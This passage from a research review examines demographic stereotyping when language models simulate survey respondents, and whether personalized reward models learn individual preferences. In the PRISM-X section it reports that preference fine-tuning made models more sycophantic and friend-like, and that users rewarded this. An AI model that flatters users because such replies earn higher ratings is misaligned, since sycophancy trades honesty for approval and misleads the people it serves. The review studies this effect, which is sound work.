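The dialogue results need the same caution. Homogenization fell for all seven models, including from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. For some models, the rate depended on the conversation's length. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was still 80.5% after three turns but 23.6% after five, whereas Qwen2.5-72B's stayed above 70%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a conversation gives a model evidence about the individual that overrides the group stereotype. But a model played the respondents using their demographic profiles and invented any further details, so those details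 couldn't reveal what the real respondents valued. Five models, including GPT-5.1, were less accurate with dialogues than with profiles on both topics. Of these five, only GPT-5.1 gave answers that were further from the group's center on average than with profiles. The other four gave answers that were closer to it, even though their homogenization rates had fallen. This can happen because the rate counts the respondents who are further from the center than the model's answers, but doesn't measure how much further they are.

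Zhong and colleagues also tested four of the models on 80 real conversations from PRISM. For three of them, answers based on the conversation were significantly further from the group centers than answers based on a profile. Using real conversations avoids the problem of invented details, but greater distance from a group's center doesn't show that the answers were more accurate, meaning closer to what those participants believed.

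### What would show a real error

Exaggerated group differences would be one sign that a model is not following Cronbach's rule. Under that rule, the differences a model predicts between groups should equal the real ones if it knows the group averages exactly, and should be smaller if it is unsure of them.

Zhong and colleagues also measured whether models exaggerate the differences between groups. They divided the distance between groups in a model's answers by the distance in people's answers, so a ratio above 1 means exaggeration. With profiles, the ratio was above 1 for five models, though barely for Llama-3.1-70B (1.03). It was highest for QwQ-32B (1.77), which had a lower homogenization rate than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates, but its ratio was 0.95, so it didn't exaggerate group differences overall. With dialogues, only two models were still above 1.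 This is better evidence that dialogues help than the fall in homogenization is, although some of the other models now understated the differences by about half.

Chen and colleagues' results appear to show much greater exaggeration. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. This measure has a flaw similar to that of the homogenization rate. A model that gave each group's exact average to all its members would score 100%, because its answers would vary only between groups. Asking for a single answer can also magnify a small difference between groups. If 52% of one group and 48% of another support a policy, the best single guess is "support" for everyone in the first group and "oppose" for everyone in the second.

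Asking a model for the probability of each answer should reduce this problem, but the models still overstated how much a person's answers depend on their group. Chen and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers correctly identified the group with the most extreme views on a question. They identified the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these errors may be due to chance, because there were only about 100 simulated respondents per question.

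In a more direct test, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 language models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were, with and without a demographic profile, and compared the ratings with those of real annotators from each group. It then checked whether a profile moved a model's average rating by as much as the group's ratings differed from other people's. On offensiveness, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, and the profile moved the ratings of models trained to follow instructions by 0.080.

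Part of such a shift may be unrelated to the group, because adding any profile can raise or lower ratings. Subtracting one group's figures from another's removes this general effect. The table shows these differences for the instruction-trained models.

| Difference in average rating | Offensiveness | Politeness | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White, people | +.070 | +.029 | +.043 |
| Black minus White, models | +.106 | −.048 | +.047 |
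| Asian minus White, people | +.015 | −.026 | −.030 |
| Asian minus White, models | +.036 | −.022 | +.018 |
| Women minus men, people | −.003 | −.004 | +.029 |
| Women minus men, models | +.043 | −.011 | +.014 |

On offensiveness, the models exaggerated the two racial differences and predicted a gender difference that barely exists. On politeness and intimacy, they got some differences almost exactly right and reversed others. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles move models toward a stereotype instead of the group's real judgments. That fits the offensiveness results well, but the results on the other two tasks look more like unreliable knowledge than consistent exaggeration.

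The other sign of error would be that a model ignores available evidence about the person. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's answers for different members of a group were still more alike than real people's, even when the model had information about each individual's behavior. The model may have ignored that information, but a good predictor's answers would also be more alike than people's. A stronger test would check whether the information made the predictions more accurate, and whether another method could have learned more from it, as ridge regression did with the records behind digital twins.

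Zhong and colleagues' last experiment has the same limitation. They gave GPT-5.1 each respondent's profile and a few statements based on that respondent's survey answers, for example that the person strongly valued family. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements may have acted as further clues to the person's group. But the rate would also rise if the statements had helped the model avoid answers that were far from both the group's center and the person's own view. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and deciding between the two explanations would require measuring accuracy.

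### Starting from the group

The main argument for using group averages is that they improve predictions about new users. If an assistant has no information about a new user except their age, and age is related to a preference, the age group's average has a smaller expected error than the average of all users. The group average should matter less as the assistant gets more data about the user.

The earlier example of a liking for formal replies shows how quickly this can happen. Each rating had a noise variance of 4, and the liking had a variance of 1 across users. Suppose there are two equally large groups, whose averages are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the population mean. For a user in the first group, knowing the group raises the estimate by 0.3 before any ratings, by 0.24 after one rating and by only 0.06 after sixteen.

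People may reason in roughly this way. According to Jussim's summary of the research, beliefs about groups often influence judgments of a person when there is little clear information about that person, but have little or no effect when there is plenty. The few studies that tested whether relying on these beliefs made judgments of individuals more accurate typically found that it did, but Jussim considers the studies too few for a general conclusion.

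This starting point helps more on some subjects than on others. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) compared several kinds of information about people whose ratings a model had to predict. The person's past ratings were the most useful, followed by a written description of the person's values that a language model had inferred from those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Together with Orlikowski and colleagues' results for new annotators, this suggests that a demographic starting point, even when legitimate, is often of almost no use for predicting a person's ratings.

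Predicting judgments from a person's group can also be unfair, because it may make predictions more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. Averaged over all groups, profiles made little difference to Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-trained models. But they brought the models' ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and moved them further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest loss was in predicting Black women's ratings of offensiveness.

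Leaving out the profile also favors some groups. Without one, every instruction-trained model matched White annotators' ratings more closely than Black or Asian annotators' ratings. A shared reward model has a similar bias toward whichever group supplies most of its training data. So the fairness objection is strongest against inaccurate beliefs about groups, and is a weaker argument for treating everyone as the average user.

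Even correct group averages can make predictions worse for people who are atypical of their group. In the six-user example, switching from the item mean to the correct age-group means reduces the average squared error from 3.67 to 2.67. But for the younger user who gave a 4 and the older user who gave a 6, the squared error rises from 1 to 4. If an assistant offers these users only what their age group likes, it may also never get evidence that they differ, because they can't choose anything else.

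Developers can reduce this problem by grouping people by their judgments instead of their demographics. Sorensen and colleagues used people's ratings of other texts to sort them into clusters with similar values. Eight clusters predicted new ratings better than the best demographic grouping of comparable size. For ratings of toxic conversations and for American opinions, the clusters did about as well as a separate description of each person. For hate speech and moral judgments, they kept much less of the information about individuals, so a model would need more information about a person than their cluster.

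## Personal reward models tested on real preferences

People's survey answers contain a large stable signal about how they differ from one another, and digital twins recover only a small part of it. Several teams have looked for a similar signal in people's choices between AI responses. In the most carefully controlled test so far, information about individual users did not measurably improve predictions, although other studies found small gains.

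### How a low-rank reward model works

Most of these personal reward models give each user their own weights for a few shared scoring functions. An existing reward model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embedding has 4,096 numbers in the main experiments below, and it stays fixed. The developer then trains the scoring functions, which are called directions. Each direction is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the embedding, and a response's score on it is the weighted sum of those numbers. If a direction happens to track formality, formal replies score high on it.

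With K directions, and weights w₁ to w_K for a particular user,

user's score = w₁ × (score on direction 1) + … + w_K × (score on direction K)

The design is called low-rank because K numbers per user and K numbers per response determine every user's score for every response. Training adjusts the directions and all users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. For a new user, the developer keeps the directions fixed and fits only that user's weights. With eight directions, that means fitting eight numbers instead of 4,096.

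*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) required each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. With a single direction, every user's weight would have to be 1, so if that direction tracked formality, the model would rank the more formal reply higher for everybody. Adding a second direction that is the mirror image of the first lets the model represent opposite tastes. A user with weights of 0.7 on formality and 0.3 on its mirror image prefers formal replies, and a user with 0.2 and 0.8 prefers casual ones.

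Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights in their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, and split each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = population weights + personal weights

If the population weight on formality is 0.6, a user whose personal weight is −1 has a total weight of −0.4, so the model ranks casual replies higher for that user.

A test with artificial users confirmed that a model with signed weights needs one fewer direction. With a single direction, Reward Basis Decomposition was right 89.0% of the time, while LoRe was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. LoRe reached 88.8% with two directions.

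### A gain that disappeared

LoRe's original results seemed to strongly support personal reward models. Bose and colleagues split PRISM's participants into 643 training users and 643 new users, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a shared reward model that used the same embeddings.

LoRe's released code contained the formatting bug that let a model identify rejected responses by their brackets and quotation marks. Eldagla and colleagues corresponded with LoRe's developers and report that the bug affected the published figures. With the formatting corrected, LoRe was no more accurate than the base reward model that supplied its embeddings. The bug's exact effect on the published 71.0% is unclear, because accuracy before the correction was about 98%. The code also mistakenly loaded a column of numbers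 from an internal layer instead of the base model's trained scoring layer.

In the original results, LoRe was exactly as accurate for new users as for users in its training data, whereas the other trained models were 3 to 12 points less accurate for new users. A formatting clue could explain LoRe's result, because it would work equally well for everyone, but it doesn't explain why the other models benefited less from it.

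Lee and colleagues reran LoRe on PRISM, training all of a small language model instead of keeping the embeddings fixed. LoRe scored 60.0% and a shared reward model scored 60.1%. On summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe beat the shared model by 1.8 points with 100 training examples per annotator and by 0.8 points with 150. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, and if they came from learning about individuals, we would expect the advantage to grow with more data.

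Lee and colleagues' own model reached 61.8% on PRISM, 1.7 points above the shared model. It represents each user as a range of possible preferences instead of a single set of weights, and it makes more cautious predictions when the shared directions rank a pair differently. Its advantage over the shared model may have little to do with individual preferences. When Lee and colleagues replaced the cautious predictions with ordinary ones, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the shared model. The model's lead over the next-best personal model was also largest with only one example from each new user, which Lee and colleagues attribute to preference patterns learned from the whole population. Giving every user the same weights and measuring accuracy again would show how much the individual weights add.

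### Removing the personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues tested Reward Basis Decomposition on 200 annotators from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. The base reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices correctly. Reward Basis Decomposition was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the base model, and LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe had largely memorized its training data, where it was right 99.5% of the time.

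The whole improvement came from the population weights. Setting all personal weights to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs.

Tuning had selected the strongest penalty tested on the personal weights, but the weights didn't help with any weaker penalty or with no penalty either. They also didn't help for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons.

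The researchers trained the model on 140 annotators, then fitted personal weights for 60 others. The personal weights made predictions for these new users slightly worse.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population weights only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
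| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five comparisons, the model was probably fitting noise, although the 1.2-point loss is no larger than the variation between runs. The population weights alone were 2.9 points more accurate than the base model for people who had contributed no training data.

The results on PRISM were the same. On one split of the data, the population weights predicted 63.3% of choices and the base model 59.0%, but the personal weights brought no reliable gain. In both datasets, a model fitted to another user chosen at random predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own model did.

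The population part also seems to be shared by most annotators. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves, a model fitted to one half predicted the other half's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for that half's own model. But the population direction from PRISM correctly predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the base model did. So the 3-point improvement may partly reflect how one dataset's replies were written, or who judged them, rather than what people like in general.

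The qualities that the population direction rewards are hard to put into words. It leaned slightly toward confident, helpful and fluent text, and was not simply a preference for longer replies. But these measurements depended on which language model had written the example texts. For repetition, examples from two language models gave directions that were nearly unrelated and slightly opposed.

### What the null result can show

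The result is good evidence that this kind of model, with these embeddings, doesn't learn useful personal preferences from the comparisons in PRISM or Community Alignment, but it doesn't show that people lack such preferences.

The artificial preferences that Eldagla and colleagues planted in PRISM show that 15 comparisons per user can be enough, but these preferences were easy to find. The researchers divided users into two groups with exactly opposite tastes, which differed along a single direction in the embeddings. The difference was also large, at half the typical distance between two responses. A real preference might apply only to some topics, or concern something that the embeddings don't represent. The experiment can't test the second possibility, because the researchers added their signal directly to the embeddings. Even among the artificial users designed to have distinct tastes,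 the method matched only about half to their own planted direction.

The variation of 0.19 points also describes repeated runs on the same 200 people. A different 200 might disagree more.

### Responses written for one user

Ma and colleagues designed Personalized RewardBench so that information about the user would help a model pick the right response. Leading reward models score 70% to 75% without that information, while a model given the user's list of wishes scores 98% to 99%. The gap of more than 20 points looks like accuracy that only personal information could supply.

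But the users in this benchmark never chose between the responses. A language model that could see the list wrote both responses, so a model given the list only has to work out which response follows it. The 98% to 99% accuracy shows that the list distinguishes the two responses, but it doesn't measure how predictable a user's choices are. The lists also tend to describe what an answer should cover, which may depend more on the user's situation than on their taste.

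Style also helps identify the intended response. Simple classifiers given only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked it 61% to 65% of the time. However, Ma and colleagues trained these classifiers on the benchmark itself. Rewording every response barely changed the accuracy of ordinary reward models, so those models probably weren't relying on style.

Comparing accuracy with and without a user's history is a better test of personal information. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on comparisons from another source, with and without a written profile of each user. For models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic, once by 7.4 points. For models built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it raised accuracy in only 5 of 15. The highest accuracy with a profile was 70.5%, slightly below the 71.2% that a plain Bradley–Terry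 model reached without one. Some of the versions without a profile still had other information about the user, so these comparisons may understate how much personal information can raise accuracy.

Ma and colleagues got better results by training a separate model to predict a user's list of wishes for the current question from their earlier questions. Giving the predicted list to reward models often made them more accurate than they were without any user information. The improvement may come from information about the individual user, but the model was also given the current question and could have predicted what anybody asking it would want. Repeating the test with a different user's history would help distinguish between these explanations.

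### Returning to the people who supplied the data

In 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to PRISM's participants and asked 530 of them to judge models trained on their own earlier ratings. Each participant talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model,
- the same model fine-tuned on all participants' choices pooled together,
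- a personal version fine-tuned on the same choices, with a learned code for each participant,
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

The personal version is structured much like LoRe. Each participant's code is a weighted combination of components that all participants share. But there is no separate reward model, because training adjusts the language model directly to make preferred replies more likely.

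| Model | Share of first replies chosen | Rating after conversation, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the personal model's advantage over the generic one in ratings. The remaining difference, 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, was statistically significant. The difference in first choices was of borderline significance, and when participants ranked the models after their conversations, they did not reliably place the personal model above the pooled one.

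This is the best evidence that personal training can please the people whose data it uses, because real users judged real conversations. However, the personal and pooled models also differed in how they were trained, so the 1.5-point difference may not come from information about individuals. The experiment did not check this by running the personal model with a stranger's code.

The pooled model's success also shows that learning average preferences can involve learning sycophancy and length. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, according to ratings by another language model. With length and other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Fine-tuned models also wrote longer replies, and participants were much more likely to choose longer first replies. The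 model with a description in its prompt wrote the shortest replies, which explains much of its poor result.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using their profile. When it ranked the models from the participants' own conversations, its overall preferences had a .99 correlation with the human ones. But it picked the participant's favorite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings identified the model they had ranked first 69% of the time.

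### Faces, art, photographs and jokes

Evidence that a model can learn a person's taste from a few judgments is clearer outside AI. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analyzed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. Each item has a position on several shared dimensions, and a model infers how a person uses those dimensions from some of their judgments, then predicts the others. Nobody in the test had contributed to the model's training.

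Higashi compared models that allow people to differ in increasingly flexible ways. The simplest makes the same predictions for everyone. The next multiplies each dimension by a positive weight for each person, so people can care more or less about a dimension but can't reverse its direction. A more flexible model allows reversals, and the most flexible adds personal reactions to particular items.

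For most of the datasets, 10 to 20 judgments from a person were enough to improve on the model without individual differences. The photograph datasets needed about 100, and one set of face ratings showed no gain. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across items, calculated for each person and then averaged.

| Ratings | Same prediction for everyone | Positive weights | Reversals allowed |
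|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces, 20 ratings per person | .590 | .622 | No reliable gain |
| Artworks, 100 ratings per person | .432 | .554 | .575 |
| Some of the same artworks, 129 students, 100 ratings per person | .473 | .501 | .508 |

Item means inflate these within-person correlations in every column, so only the differences between columns reflect knowledge of individuals. A person's general generosity can't explain those differences, and it wouldn't help predict choices either.

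For faces, people differed in how much each dimension mattered to them, and Higashi found no reliable sign of reversed preferences. For art, people differed mainly in how much they liked abstract works compared with figurative ones. About 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population on this dimension, but they were part of a single continuous distribution that extended past zero rather than a separate group.

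The gain from individual information was about a quarter as large when 129 university students in Japan and China judged some of the same artworks. Higashi could not determine whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible for the difference.

These gains don't seem to come from inferring which groups a person belongs to. In the larger art dataset, the numbers the model inferred about each person predicted very well whether they liked abstract art, but did not predict their age or sex well.

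### Do personal weights need to be negative?

Positive weights alone achieved about 85% of the total gain in the larger art dataset, so LoRe's rule against negative weights may not be a serious limitation, even if more than a quarter of people reverse the main dimension of taste. Higashi explains that a model that learns its own dimensions can partly account for a reversal, much as LoRe can by learning both a direction and its opposite. Negative weights are still useful when a model has few directions, and they make it easier to see who disagrees with the majority.

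The choice of weights can't explain the missing personal signal in AI preferences. Reward Basis Decomposition allows weights that reverse a direction, but its single-direction model reversed that direction for only 13 of 1,000 fitted users. Although the penalty on personal weights discourages reversals, removing it from the eight-direction model did not improve accuracy.

### Why taste in art may be easier to recover

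We can compare these results with those for reward models by converting the correlations into pairwise accuracy. If ratings and predictions follow bell curves and we draw pairs of items at random, a correlation of r corresponds to an accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. By this formula, information about the individual raises accuracy from about 64% to 70% for the larger art dataset, from 70% to 71% for faces, and from 66% to 67% for the students. A gain of about six points would have been obvious in Community Alignment, but gains of about one point would be easier to miss, especially in PRISM.

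One possible reason for the difference is that the AI responses were too similar. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM. Standard training methods could not learn preferences for traditional values from PRISM's replies, but learned them much better from deliberately varied ones. Kang proves a related result about users in an idealized low-rank model, where learning is efficient only if the users' weights together cover every direction that could change which response is best. If none of the users care about humor, the model can't learn to recognize it from their choices.

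Personal weights didn't help on Community Alignment either, even though its responses were varied, so similar responses can't be the whole explanation. But those responses varied mainly in the values they expressed, and may have differed less in tone or detail.

The number of judgments per person also isn't an obvious explanation. PRISM has few, but the median annotator in the Community Alignment test had 225 comparisons, or roughly 75 choices, since picking one reply out of four produces three comparisons. A choice contains less information than a rating from 0 to 100, but 20 ratings were enough to produce a clear gain for art. The number of people doesn't explain it either. When Higashi cut the larger art dataset to 129 raters with 227 ratings each, most of the gain remained.

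Noise probably contributes, since people are often inconsistent when they judge AI responses. But noise doesn't always hide individual differences. In one of the face datasets, people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed. Two halves of the same person's arrangements correlated only about .3, yet the model still predicted individuals better than the population average did. We don't know how stable each person's judgments of AI responses are, because neither PRISM nor Community Alignment includes planned repeat judgments. If most of the disagreement in Community Alignment is noise, no model could have done much better.

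The embeddings are another likely cause. Eldagla and colleagues took theirs from a reward model trained to give each response the same score for everyone, and that training doesn't favor embeddings that encode features some people like and others dislike equally. Higashi's results show that poor features can limit what a model learns. For fashion images, the features predicted even the average ratings badly, and positive weights added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues' rerun of LoRe is evidence against this explanation, since training the whole language model didn't help on PRISM. But their language model was small and PRISM has little data per person, so Community Alignment would be a better test.

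Finally, preferences between responses may depend on the subject. Any painting can be more or less abstract, so every rating is evidence of a person's taste for abstraction. But someone who wants a brief answer about tax may want a long and gentle one about grief. A model with a single weight for brevity would average the two and show no preference. Higashi's students rated art, fashion and landscapes, and those who reversed the shared dimensions in one domain were no more likely than the others to reverse them in another.
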